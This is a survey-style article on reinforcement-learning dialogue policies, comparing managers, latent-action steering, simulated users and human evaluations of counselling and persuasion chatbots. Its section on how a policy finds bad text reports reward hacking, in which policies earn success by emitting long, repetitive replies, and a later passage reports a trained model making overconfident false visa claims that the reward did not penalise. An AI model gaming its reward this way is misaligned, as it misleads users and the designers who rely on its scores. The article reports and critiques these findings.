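Google researchers had also begun to let neural networks write the candidate replies in *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (2022). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (Gupta, Chow and colleagues, 2023) developed new ways to train the manager that picks among those replies. One general model and nine specialists, for intents such as empathy, cheerfulness, rage and questioning, each write five replies. All ten models share the same encoder and decoder and differ only in the hidden signal passed from the encoder to the decoder. The manager scores all 50 replies and picks one, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be picked.

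The reward was how positive a simulated user sounded over five turns. Gupta and colleagues compared managers that plan ahead with one that considers only the next reaction (γ = 0):

| Manager | Trained on Reddit chat | Trained on film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Next reaction only | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| Best standard planning method | 4.25 | 1.47 |
| Planning methods built for the ten experts | 4.46 to 4.65 | 2.61 to 3.62 |

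Looking ahead improved the adapted methods' scores, especially on film dialogue, but gave standard reinforcement learning essentially no gain. These scores also depend on a separate model that predicts the user's next utterance. Without it, no method scored above 1.14 on Reddit chat, and all scored below zero on film dialogue. The scale is unclear, since five turns with a top reward of 1 per turn and the stated γ of 0.8 can't add up to more than 3.36. The published totals are probably undiscounted.

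Eighty people gave about 600 ratings of the version trained on Reddit chat. The best manager averaged 0.88 for fluency, and a manager trained by imitation averaged 0.67. Another adapted manager scored only 0.72, although it chose from the same experts' replies as the best one. Fluent options therefore don't guarantee a fluent conversation, because a manager that only selects replies can still pick the clumsier ones.

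### Lighthouse chooses who answers

The chatbot in *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about the civil rights movement in South Carolina, using archives where an invented fact could do real harm. At each turn, a manager chooses between answers from two components: a small Llama model that can attempt any question, and a rule-based program that returns answers reviewed by historians, with citations.

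Aydin and colleagues describe this manager as learning its policy from past interactions, but it involves no reinforcement learning. In *SafeGenChat*, Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain the underlying procedure using a chatbot about HIV. The rule-based program answers every question until it has answered 15, and it continues to answer very risky ones after that. The language model then answers the other questions first. The manager combines the model's confidence, the risk, and how closely the model's past answers matched the rule-based ones into a score. If the score is too low, the rule-based answer replaces the model's. If a reviewed answer already exists, the model's answer must also resemble it.

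The record of past matches grows with use, so the manager's behaviour can change over time. But people set the thresholds, there is no reward, and a list of keywords determines the risk. SafeGenChat leaves learned versions to future work. The Lighthouse test used default thresholds and a keyword list for civil rights history.

That test used 50 factual questions and ten that called for judgement, and scored each answer on six measures of how closely its text resembled a reference. The rule-based program came first on the factual questions and the hybrid second, which is unsurprising because the designers had trained the rule-based program on questions from the same collection. A hybrid is worth having for questions that nobody prepared for, and the test had none. The team also did not report how often the manager chose each component, whether those choices were right, or how the answers read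 to users.

### What stays fixed

These systems leave different things open at each turn, and so give an engineer different kinds of control:

| System | Fixed in advance | Open at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| DialogXpert | The list of moves and their instructions | Which moves are on the shortlist |
| Google's manager and the mixture of experts | How the manager scores a reply | Which replies are on offer |
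| Lighthouse | The two components and the rules for choosing between them | Which component answers |

Suppose a clinic wants its smoking counsellor never to improvise medical advice. With DialogXpert, an engineer can delete "information" and "providing suggestions" from the list, and the policy will never choose them. The language model may still mention nicotine patches in a reflection, because the list restricts the purpose of a sentence but not its content.

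Google's manager offers a firmer guarantee because the engineer can check the providers' material in advance and remove anything unsafe. The mixture of experts has no such list to check, and any of its ten experts might generate a reply that mentions a drug. A low score makes that reply unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so the clinic would need a separate filter.

With a manager like Lighthouse's, the word "tablets" in a smoker's question could trigger a pharmacist-approved answer, which the smoker would receive unchanged. But if the smoker writes "the stuff I take for my heart", the keyword list may miss it, and the language model may answer instead.

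## Steering with learned signals instead of named moves

A policy can output a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a move that people can read. The generator receives the vector as an extra input, and the numbers get their meaning only from training. Researchers call such a choice a latent action.

A vector could carry details that a label like "reflection" leaves out, such as which part of the smoker's remark to reflect. Designers also don't have to write a list of moves, which takes expert work. He, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* that such a list may be incomplete. The latent action in *LAVA* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2020) has ten variables with 20 possible values each, which gives 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations, compared with 13 moves in DREAM.

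When a policy steers with learned vectors, nobody can read its plan. A clinic that wants to rule out medical advice can delete "information" from DialogXpert's list of moves, but a vector has no such entry to delete. Controllability is also harder to measure, because there is no label to compare with the text. Researchers can get only a rough idea of what a vector means, and only after training, by checking which utterances have similar vectors. These utterances tend to share a topic or purpose.

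### More success, worse sentences

The clearest measurements of lost fluency come from MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants. In these experiments, an encoder turns the conversation into a latent action, and a decoder turns the action into a reply. Both first learn to reproduce the human operators' replies. Reinforcement learning then changes only the encoder, which acts as the policy. The reward is the success rate, which measures whether the system offered something that met the user's criteria and supplied all the information requested.

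BLEU again measures how closely the wording overlaps with the operator's reply. A moderate fall in the score may partly reflect different choices about what to say, but a score near zero means almost no human phrasing is left.

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, compared latent actions with reinforcement learning on every word. The table also includes the best model from Lubis and colleagues, with BLEU converted to the same scale:

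| System | Success before | Success after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, every word | 61.0% | 79.1% | 18.9 | 1.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, latent actions | 57.4% | 79.2% | 19.1 | 12.8 |
| Lubis and colleagues, latent actions | 58.0% | 83.4% | 18 | 12 |

Latent actions prevented the collapse that came with word-level training, but BLEU still fell by a third. Perplexity rose from 4.05 to 5.22 with latent actions and from 3.98 to 17.11 with word-level training.

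Latent actions also kept utterances more varied when Zhao and colleagues trained systems to bargain over books, hats and balls. The word-level system learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until its simulated opponent gave in, and ended up using only five different utterances across all test scenarios. The system with latent actions went from 58 different utterances to 202.

On MultiWOZ, the 83.4% is slightly higher than the human operators' success rate of 82.3%, but this is due more to the test than to the system. The user's next turn always comes from the recorded conversation, whatever the system has just written. No user gets confused or gives up, so a garbled reply doesn't lower the success rate if it contains the right items.

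### How a policy finds bad text

In *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*, Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas (2022) show how reinforcement learning can reward a policy for long, repetitive replies. Their latent action is a vector of 200 continuous numbers, and the decoder is a small recurrent network. During supervised training, the decoder learns to generate text from vectors in a limited region. Reinforcement learning can then push the policy outside that region, where the decoder's output is unpredictable. Some of this output is long and repetitive, and a long reply is more likely to contain every item that the success test requires. The policy therefore earns a reward for choosing unusual vectors, and further training makes it choose them more often.

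In one printed example, a user asks for a hotel booking's reference number, and the reply repeats the placeholders for the hotel's name, reference and telephone number dozens of times. Another user wants just an address and gets it several times, along with a telephone number. Both conversations counted as successes. Without safeguards, the policy could reach a top success rate with a BLEU score of effectively zero.

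One safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r = success − β D_KL[π(z | c) ‖ p(z)]

Here c is the conversation so far, z is the latent vector, and π(z | c) is the distribution from which the policy draws z. The prior p(z) is a standard bell-shaped distribution that also kept the vectors within bounds during supervised training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

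If the policy's distribution has the same spread as the prior but its centre is a distance d away, the divergence is d²/2. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 at a distance of 1 and 0.45 at a distance of 3, while the reward for a success is 1. Moving from 1 to 3 therefore increases the expected reward, net of the penalty, only if it raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points.

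The weight β controls the tradeoff between success and staying close to familiar vectors. At β = 0, the policy can choose any vector without penalty. If β is very large, the policy draws from the same distribution in every conversation, because the prior doesn't depend on c, and it no longer plans. The penalty also doesn't depend on the generated text, so a bad sentence from a familiar vector adds nothing to it.

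The other safeguard is replay. The program stores replies that led to success and swaps each new training example for a stored one with probability λ. In tests averaged over three runs, both safeguards improved success and BLEU. Replay helped more, especially with BLEU, and the combination worked best. But too much replay limited exploration. Even with replay, BLEU fell roughly linearly as training went on, so the length of training is another setting that trades fluency for success.

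The final system reached 95.9% success with a BLEU score of 10.3. A version with categorical latent actions had a success rate about four points lower (92.1%) and a BLEU score four points higher (14.3). These success rates are not comparable with those in the table because the benchmark's scoring program had changed in the meantime. That change alone raised the success rate of Lubis and colleagues' best model from 83.4% to 94.8%.

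Vlastelica and colleagues advise against adding BLEU to the reward because reliable measures of coherence are hard to build and someone would have to decide how to weigh BLEU against success. Their penalty also needs a weight, but the policy can't raise its score by copying stock phrases.

### Two vectors in front of a frozen model

Those decoders were small networks trained on one collection of conversations. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead steers a pretrained model, Llama-2-7B-chat, whose parameters stay frozen. Before each reply, a small planner takes in the model's internal summary of the conversation and outputs 64 numbers. A fixed matrix expands these numbers into two vectors the size of the model's word embeddings, which go before the conversation as if they were two extra words.

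Training starts with self-cloning, in which the planner and matrix learn to produce vectors that leave the model's normal behaviour unchanged. The team then freezes the matrix, adds random noise to the planner's outputs, and collects 10,000 three-round conversations. The planner learns from this fixed collection with TD3+BC, an algorithm that raises the expected reward while keeping the planner's choices close to the recorded ones. This closeness term serves much the same purpose as the penalty above. GPT-3.5 provides the reward by rating each simulated social encounter on seven qualities, including whether the character achieved its goal, was believable and looked after the relationship.

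GPT-4 judged the final test:

| System | Partner: Llama 2 | Partner: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered Llama 2 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| After self-cloning | 3.24 | 3.29 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.59 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 | 3.65 |

The 68% confidence intervals are about ±0.13. The improvement over unsteered Llama 2 is therefore 1.8 standard errors with one partner and 2.4 with the other, which is fairly good evidence that steering helped. The lead over GPT-4 is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

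Li and colleagues write that their design avoids the language degradation seen in earlier work, but they don't report a measurement of fluency. Their only observation about fluency is in a footnote, where they say that in preliminary studies, using more vectors could make the language worse. Believability is one of the seven rated qualities, but they publish only the combined score.

Another result suggests that the model is sensitive to these artificial words. After self-cloning, which should leave behaviour unchanged, the score was 3.24 with the vectors at the front, 2.72 at the end, and 1.67 between the scenario and the conversation. We can't tell from the score whether the text became ungrammatical or only less effective.

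### Learning latent moves from recorded conversations

LDPP, a planner by He and colleagues, learns its own latent moves from recorded conversations. An encoder represents each reply as a weighted average of 24 learned vectors. A module called the P-Former turns this average into a few artificial words, from which a frozen language model has to reconstruct the reply. If the reconstruction succeeds, the averaged vector has captured something useful about what the speaker was doing.

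The planner then learns to predict the vector from the conversation before the reply, using only turns that ChatGPT rated well enough. The last stage is reinforcement learning on the same recordings, with an average of ChatGPT's ratings as the reward, as in PPDPP. The system uses these rewards to estimate each choice's advantage A, which is how much better the choice was than expected. The P-Former keeps learning to reproduce the recorded replies, but each reply is weighted in proportion to exp(A). A reply with an advantage of 0.5 counts 1.65 times as much as one with an advantage of 0, and a reply with an advantage of −1 counts 0.37 times as much.

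This seems much safer for fluency than letting a policy search for text that earns high reward. The P-Former only imitates replies in its training data, and a weighted average of 24 vectors always stays within the region they span.

All the systems below used the 1.8-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5, except for the ChatGPT row. The percentages are success rates with simulated users:

| System | Emotional support | Donation |
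|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained Qwen | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, better of two settings | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| PPDPP | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| LDPP without reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 57.0% |
| LDPP | 90.3% | 79.5% |
| Unconstrained ChatGPT | 81.0% | 46.0% |

Without reinforcement learning, LDPP did about as well as the unconstrained model in emotional support and worse in persuasion, so the latent moves were of little use until the planner learned which ones to choose. The full method's advantage in emotional support held up when a later version of ChatGPT was the judge, with LDPP scoring 86.0% and unconstrained Qwen 47.5%. The method is less "simulation-free" than the paper's title suggests, because the training data for the donation task included 5,579 conversations that ChatGPT generated by continuing the openings of 797 human ones.

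Three annotators compared 50 emotional-support conversations. Overall, they preferred LDPP to PPDPP in 68% of comparisons and PPDPP in 10%. LDPP's lead over the fine-tuned model was much smaller (26% to 18%), and it clearly lost to that model on exploring the patient's problem (6% to 32%). He et al. observed that LDPP seldom asks for details and often goes straight to suggestions. DREAM's single policy had the same fault, but an engineer could read "Give solution" in its log, whereas someone has to read LDPP's conversations to notice the habit.

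The annotators did not rate fluency. The closest evidence on it comes from varying the number of artificial words. The average final reward was 0.699 with two words, 0.619 with 16 and 0.628 with 24. He and colleagues attribute the drop to noise that harms the generated replies. This is plausible, but the reward measures task success, which could also fall because of worse planning.

### Adjusting the prompt

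Steering with vectors requires access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Two designs from 2026 change the prompt text instead.

In *SafeCtrl-RL*, Orme, Yu and Tan (2026) train a policy to make a model's replies safer through repeated attempts. The model answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores the answer for quality and safety. If the scores are too low, the policy picks one of 11 ways to rebuild the system prompt from the record of earlier attempts, such as including all of it, only a summary, or the best and worst answers. The options' names describe what goes into the prompt, so an engineer can't tell from them what the next reply will do.

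The policy learns by Q-learning from 36 numbers, including recent scores and the estimated risk of the request. Some of the others, such as the share of training episodes completed, describe the training run instead of the conversation. With quality q and safety s both between 0 and 1, the reward is

r = q⁶s⁴

or zero if the answer fails a minimum safety check. The high powers make it strict: an answer with 0.9 on both scores earns only 0.35.

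On 600 unsafe requests, the learned policy raised the average reward across four small models from 0.305 without safeguards to 0.818. Always including the full record reached 0.807, so learning when to use each option added only 0.011. The policy beat every fixed option on two of the models but did worse than the best one on the other two. Its clearer benefit is speed, since it needed about 3.7 attempts per request, while most fixed options needed 4.5 to 5.2.

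Orme and colleagues report their quality score, which includes coherence and relevance, only in combination with safety, so the text could have become safer without becoming more coherent. The same evaluator supplied both the training reward and the test score. Each test was a single request, and the team leaves multi-turn conversations to future work.

*Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026) steers dialogue without training. Three language models play people with different interests, such as a farmer and a conservationist, and discuss questions like public access to farmland. Three weights, each from 0 to 2, set how much each speaker should rely on its persona, the earlier discussion and retrieved evidence. The program converts each weight into one of three written instructions, so 0.9 and 1.2 produce the same prompt. This gives only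 27 combinations, few enough for people to read them all.

These are the results for the farmland debates without an additional template for structuring replies. Non-repetition is higher when a speaker's reply differs more from its previous one:

| Weights | Replies with a rebuttal | Replies using evidence | Non-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1.0 | 28% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Persona at 1.5 | 45% | 5% | 0.26 |
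| Evidence at 1.5 | 28% | 30% | 0.30 |

The weights had the intended effects, but raising either one made speakers repeat themselves more. The effects were less predictable with a short template containing a request for evidence, where lowering the evidence weight to 0.5 raised the use of evidence from 28% to 39%. Bo and colleagues did not measure fluency, and non-repetition is only a partial substitute, since random words would score well on it.

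### Would a newer model stay fluent?

None of these papers measures whether a modern language model becomes less fluent as reinforcement learning pushes its latent inputs towards higher rewards. Ma and colleagues note that some designers freeze the generator to prevent such degradation, but BLEU scores still fell in the MultiWOZ experiments, where the decoders were also frozen during reinforcement learning. A policy can still give a frozen generator inputs that it never learned to handle.

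A modern model may well be harder to disrupt, because it has learned to write from far more text than a small decoder trained on a few thousand conversations. Dialogue Action Tokens and LDPP also restrict their policies to choices close to their training data. But both teams found signs of trouble when they added more artificial words.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a test that could settle the question. They saved the system repeatedly during training, measured the reward and perplexity of each saved version, and plotted the best reward under each perplexity limit. If the reward rises only at higher limits, the policy is achieving success by making the dialogue less fluent. Researchers could repeat this test with a current open-weight model and add human ratings.

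## Simulated users and what the policy learns from them

PPDPP, DREAM and DialogXpert all learned from conversations in which a language model played the user, because people can't easily supply enough of them. DREAM's training took 18,655 conversations, which a computer completed in 16 hours. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people planned trips, meals and similar things with an AI assistant, each spending two to three hours on an average of 14.5 short conversations. At that rate, 18,655 conversations would take people about 2,600 to 3,900 hours. Simulated users also spare real ones, such as smokers who want help, from the many poor moves a policy tries while it learns.

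The drawback is that the policy learns what works on the program. In the equation for the value Q(s, a), the simulated user determines P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible answer. If those probabilities differ from people's, the policy may learn to make the wrong choice. Suppose that real smokers respond as in the first column of these invented figures and simulated smokers as in the second:

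| Counsellor's move | Real smokers who name a date | Simulated smokers who name a date |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 30% | 60% |
| Advice | 10% | 90% |

The policy learns to advise rather than reflect, and with real smokers it succeeds a third as often as it could. It makes this mistake because the simulator overstates how well advice works by more than it overstates how well reflection works. If the simulated smoker were 30 percentage points more likely to name a quit date after either move, reflection would still have the higher success rate.

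### Polite, wordy and easily persuaded

Wang, Geng and colleagues compared 2,124 conversations from human participants with 1,856 in which GPT models played users based on 85 invented profiles. Both groups planned trips or recipes, chose gifts, or worked out how to learn a skill. GPT-4o labelled most of the behaviour, and its labels matched manual checks at least 89% of the time.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
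|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.44 | 3.82 |
| Tokens per user turn | 37 | 178 |
| Polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Positive feedback only | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| No feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promise to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

The study didn't train a policy, so we have to infer what one would learn from these habits. The most worrying habit is that simulated users nearly always promise to follow advice, so a policy rewarded when the user agrees would learn to give advice early. The real difference in acceptance is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because people can follow advice without saying they will.

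Most people moved on to their next question without offering praise or thanks, but the simulated users almost never did. A policy trained on the simulated users might therefore treat a lack of thanks as a sign of failure and change its strategy when nothing was wrong.

Long simulated turns would teach the policy to ask real users too few questions. A simulated smoker might answer "How much do you smoke?" with a paragraph about work, the children and the balcony, so the policy could move on after one question, whereas a real smoker might just write "about ten a day". The shorter simulated conversations would add to this effect, especially with a reward like PPDPP's, which penalizes every extra turn.

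People were rude in only 0.14% of conversations, so the simulated users' politeness matters less than it may seem. People's tone was usually neutral, so the policy would mainly lack practice with curt replies.

The simulated users' ratings would also make a poor reward, because a policy can learn almost nothing when nearly every conversation earns the maximum. Simulated users gave the assistant's answers full marks for detail in 99.7% of conversations, while outside annotators did so in 88.9% of the same conversations. Human users gave full marks in 68.3% of their own conversations.

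People talked to assistants from several companies, while simulated users talked only to GPT models, but this difference doesn't explain the lack of feedback. Among the human conversations with GPT assistants, 76.5% contained no feedback. A more serious limit is that nobody planning a holiday has a reason to resist. Designers of counselling and bargaining simulators often instruct simulated users to resist, which can make them too stubborn. Ma and colleagues cite earlier reports of simulated users who accept too much and of others who keep refusing.

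### A group facilitator that behaves differently

In *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing*, Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues (2026) also report results from simulated users. They train a policy to choose the facilitator's moves in group counselling with two participants. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, takes in both participants' recent moves, embeddings of their sentences, the turn number and the current stage. The policy, trained with a version of soft actor-critic for choosing from a fixed list, uses the LSTM's output to select the next move, and a language model writes the sentence.

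The team tried four small language models, each with and without the policy. The table shows average counts, with the figure for the unconstrained model first:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 0.83 → 0.63 | 10.38 → 16.23 | 4.37 → 4.90 | 3.93 → 5.90 |
| Sustain talk | 1.83 → 2.25 | 0.80 → 1.13 | 1.87 → 2.02 | 6.67 → 6.23 |
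| Reflections | 0.12 → 3.47 | 0.05 → 0.67 | 4.07 → 5.12 | 3.30 → 4.23 |
| Questions | 3.82 → 4.87 | 0.65 → 5.05 | 5.38 → 2.75 | 4.90 → 5.68 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.246 | 0.417 | 0.095 | 0.148 |

Reflections rose significantly with all four models, as the counselling method recommends. Change talk rose significantly only with Mistral 7B and Qwen. It fell with Llama, but that fall and all the changes in sustain talk could be due to chance. Questions became more frequent with three models, although asking fewer questions is good practice according to the poster.

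The large rise in change talk with Mistral 7B is less impressive because change talk made up 93% of change and sustain talk combined both before and after training. That starting share is unusually high for participants who are supposed to need counselling. The result with Qwen is more useful, since the share rose from 37% to 49%. The choice of language model also mattered more than the policy. Without the policy, Mistral 7B's conversations contained 9.55 more instances of change talk than Llama's, while adding the policy to Mistral 7B increased the number by 5.85.

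The last row measures how much the mix of the facilitator's moves changed. If P gives the share of each move without the policy and Q gives the shares with it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here M is the average of the two mixes, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Vlastelica and colleagues used to keep a policy close to familiar vectors. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they share no moves.

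Suppose that a facilitator used 80% questions and 20% reflections before training, and the reverse afterwards. The average mix is half and half, and the divergence is 0.28. The opposite change would also score 0.28, because swapping the two mixes doesn't affect the result. The divergence doesn't show whether the facilitator improved or got worse. Llama's facilitator changed more than Qwen's (0.246 against 0.148), but only Qwen's participants voiced significantly more change talk.

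Abulimiti and colleagues describe the learned policy as strategically different and "not merely more fluent". The divergences support the claim of strategic difference, but the poster reports no measure of fluency. It also reports a shift towards planning, encouragement and solutions. The increase in solutions could be a bad sign, because DREAM's single policy collapsed into offering only solutions.

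The figures come from a conference poster, which labels them partial. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites the full 20-page paper as published in August 2026 in the proceedings of SIGDIAL, a dialogue conference. The full paper may contain more complete results.

### A user with beliefs

Ma and colleagues try to make the simulated user harder to persuade by limiting how much one sentence can change its mind. Their simulator, Cog-Sim, tracks up to four beliefs, three desires and three intentions, each with a strength from 0 to 4. It also tracks the user's mood. A classifier labels each of the system's utterances as an attempt to influence, a request for information or a social remark. Only attempts to influence can change the beliefs, desires and intentions, but any utterance can affect the mood.

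For each attempt, the simulator first works out whether the user is weighing the argument or reacting to surface cues such as the speaker's credibility:

p = ηRA / [ηRA + (1 − η)C]

R is the argument's relevance, A its quality, C the strength of the cues, and η the user's general tendency to think things through. If p is at least 0.5, the user weighs the argument. The simulator then compares the claim with the user's current views and decides whether the user accepts it, rejects it or stays undecided. A language model proposes changes to the record, and a fixed program trims them to the permitted size.

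Suppose a counsellor tells the smoker that most people feel calmer a few months after quitting. With η = 0.7, high relevance and quality (0.8 each) and weak cues (0.2), p is 0.88, so the smoker weighs the argument. If the smoker stays undecided, each attempt can move a belief by at most 0.4 and an intention by at most 0.3. Raising the intention to quit from 1 to 3 would then take at least seven attempts, so the simulated smoker has much less reason to promise anything after one piece of advice.

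In tests, Cog-Sim's simulated users responded more strongly as the arguments or offers improved. In bargaining, their average concession rose from 0.23 to 2.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. A language model also rated their replies as more natural than those of three prompted simulators in all three tasks. But the team didn't compare Cog-Sim with people's behaviour and leaves that calibration to future work, so although gradual persuasion is plausible, we don't know whether people change their minds by these amounts.

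The team then used Cog-Sim to train Qwen3-14B to choose each move and write the sentence. Their method, CSTPO, saves the simulated user's state at certain points and continues the conversation from there with different moves and wordings. A second network, the critic, learns from the outcomes to estimate how much of a result came from the move and how much from the wording. During training, the critic receives the user's hidden beliefs and mood, but Qwen3-14B never does.

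| System | Emotional support | Donation | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained Qwen3-14B | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| After imitation | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| CSTPO, critic without hidden state | 0.605 | 0.440 | 0.477 |
| Full CSTPO | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |
| Unconstrained GPT-5.5 | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |

The full method brought a 14-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-5.5. About half of the gain came from imitating people and a stronger model, before any reinforcement learning. Giving the critic the hidden state added only 0.014 to 0.020, which in the donation task means two more donors out of 100.

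All the scores come from conversations with Cog-Sim, the simulated user CSTPO trained with. The experiment doesn't show that a more realistic user produces a better policy. Testing that would require training a second policy with an ordinary prompted user and comparing the two policies on people, or at least on a third simulator.

Even a detailed simulated user can fail to teach a policy to avoid overconfident claims. In one of the printed conversations, a simulated graduate in the United States wants to travel instead of studying medicine, and CSTPO's model insists that the graduate qualifies for a British youth visa. The graduate becomes excited and plans to look up the application that night, so the conversation earns full marks. Ma and colleagues call the visa claims overconfident, but the reward did not penalise them. In the study by Wang, Geng and colleagues, the assistant made more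 false statements when talking with people than with simulated users, partly because people asked for specific things such as weather forecasts and web links. A policy that practises with less demanding users gets fewer chances to learn when to admit ignorance.

Ma and colleagues don't report a cost per conversation. Training used between 17,500 and 32,500 simulated conversations per task, many of which continued from a saved midpoint. The trained model writes a short label and a reply of at most 128 tokens each turn, so a conversation should cost little more than one with the same model before training.

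### Rehearsing with the user

*UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts to each user without training a policy in advance, by simulating the conversation beforehand with a model of a user whose "portrait" matches the real user. The portrait combines a personality trait, such as openness or neuroticism, with a decision-making style, such as analytical or directive, and GPT-5 expands it into a short description.

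The system gives every move a weight and rehearses a whole conversation, choosing moves with higher weights more often. It scores the conversation by whether it succeeded and how long it took. After each rehearsal, it shifts the weights towards the moves in the best conversation so far. For each such move a, chosen with probability P(a), the weight rises by α[1 − P(a)], and the weight of every other move a′ falls by αP(a′), where α is the learning rate. With eight equally likely moves and α = 1, one such update raises the chosen move's probability from 12.5% to 28%. The weights reflect which moves suit this user but don't depend on the turn, so the system keeps the best conversation and takes the order of moves from it.

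With Qwen2.5-14B, the buyer's gain in bargaining reached 0.6865, 56.41% higher than DialogXpert's published 0.4389. In the donation task, the success rate was 98.5%, compared with 91.3% for DialogXpert. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that DialogXpert faced a simpler test, in which the simulated users had no portraits or instructions to resist.

But UP-NRPA had a large advantage of its own, because its rehearsal partner apparently had the same portrait and used the same language model as the user in the test. With a real customer, the system would have to guess the portrait and rehearse with a program that reacts differently from the customer. The seller's prompt also allows the seller to change its target price. With GPT-4o mini, the buyer's gain was 0.9069, so the "resisting" seller gave up nearly the whole difference between the two targets. In Yang and colleagues' small test with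 people, GPT-3.5 buyers gained only 0.215 to 0.285. Those were weaker systems, but the gap is so large that the simulated seller is probably much too easy to beat.

Rehearsal adds a lot of computation to each conversation. With GPT-4o mini, success in bargaining rose from 72% with five rehearsals to 91% with 20. If each rehearsal lasts five turns and each turn needs one model call per speaker, 20 rehearsals take 200 calls before the user sees the first sentence, not counting the calls for scoring. Repeating the search at every turn would take several times as many. A deeper version, in which every round contains a complete search, needs 25 rehearsals when both levels run for five rounds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report the time or price per conversation, but they recommend ten rehearsals for emotional support to avoid excessive simulation time.

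### What was the control doing?

A large advantage over a control means little unless we know how the control chose its moves. In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) simulated 60,425 visits to a financial services website, in which a chatbot tried to persuade each visitor to contact an adviser. The policy was a contextual bandit, which learns which option works best in a given situation but doesn't plan later moves. It chose among four approaches: offering an adviser directly, building trust, showing calculations, or suggesting questions to ask. In the main comparison, 78.1% of visitors under the policy agreed to contact an adviser and ended with low resistance, compared with 46.1% under the control.

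Liss and colleagues define the control as a language model with a system prompt that decides for itself what to do. But in their results they label it "Control Random (Naive LLM)", and in an appendix they attribute its failures to random selection. The other evidence doesn't settle whether it chose at random. The control picked a suitable approach 48% of the time, about what random choice would achieve if two of the four approaches suited each visitor. But in one printed conversation it offers an adviser three times in a row, which a random choice among the four would do only once in 64 tries.

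If the control chose at random, the 32-point difference shows that choosing an approach to suit the visitor works better than random choice. It doesn't show that the policy chooses better than the language model would on its own, which is the usual reason for adding a policy. The experiment needed both a random control and one in which the model chose freely. A random control isn't always weak, since DialogXpert performed best when half of its moves were random.

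A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the policy works alongside a controller that limits what the simulated visitor can report about its own resistance, while the control had no such limits. Once resistance starts to fall, the visitor can report only the same score or a lower one on the next turn. In a stalled conversation, it can report only the same score or a higher one, so the limits don't always favour the system. But the definition of success includes low final resistance, so some of the 32 points may come from constraining the visitor, which a website can't do to a real person, rather than from persuading it.

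The change in contact rate also varied widely by type of visitor. Nearly all the average gain came from two types, young people in a hurry and sceptics about fees, whose contact rates rose from about 1% to between 64% and 69%. Three other types already agreed more than 90% of the time and gained at most 3.9 points. Among grieving visitors, the rate fell from 90.1% to 65.6%. Liss and colleagues attribute this drop to the policy trying to persuade people who needed only empathy.

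## What people report when they talk to these systems

Simulated users can't report what a conversation was like, so that evidence has to come from people. The DREAM study compared its learned policy with an unconstrained model in spoken conversations with 56 people. Participants felt more rapport with DREAM, but they rated its counselling no better, and their motivation to change didn't clearly differ. Three other recent studies tested language models with hand-written controllers. None included an unconstrained model for comparison, but two recorded complaints about repetition that help explain where such systems go wrong.

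### Talking to DREAM

For an experiment first presented in *SMART-DREAM* (2025), Galland and colleagues recruited 62 French-speaking adults aged 18 to 45 and excluded six because of technical problems. Of the rest, 27 talked to DREAM and 29 to the unconstrained model. Each participant chose a habit to discuss, answered questions about their motivation, and then spoke with an animated counsellor. Mistral Large wrote the counsellor's words in both conditions. The participants were healthy volunteers, and 47 chose exercise, six alcohol and only three smoking. The study therefore can't show much about how well DREAM would work for a smoker who wants help.

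Only rapport differed clearly, averaging 3.42 with DREAM and 2.95 with the unconstrained model on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.04). The published spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.03 to 0.91, so the true gain could be anything from negligible to large. The result is also borderline, because the article's table gives slightly different averages, 3.43 and 3.04, which with the same spreads would give a p-value of about 0.08.

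Participants also rated the counselling on 16 statements, half favourable and half unfavourable. The score is their average agreement with the favourable statements minus their average agreement with the unfavourable ones, and ranges from −3 to 3. DREAM scored 1.02 and the unconstrained model 1.07 (p = 0.51). The table again gives different averages, 1.32 and 1.25, which reverse the order, but the difference is tiny either way. Both systems scored well above zero, which Galland and colleagues treat as the threshold for acceptable counselling. That threshold is low, since slightly more agreement with the favourable statements than with the unfavourable ones is enough to exceed it.

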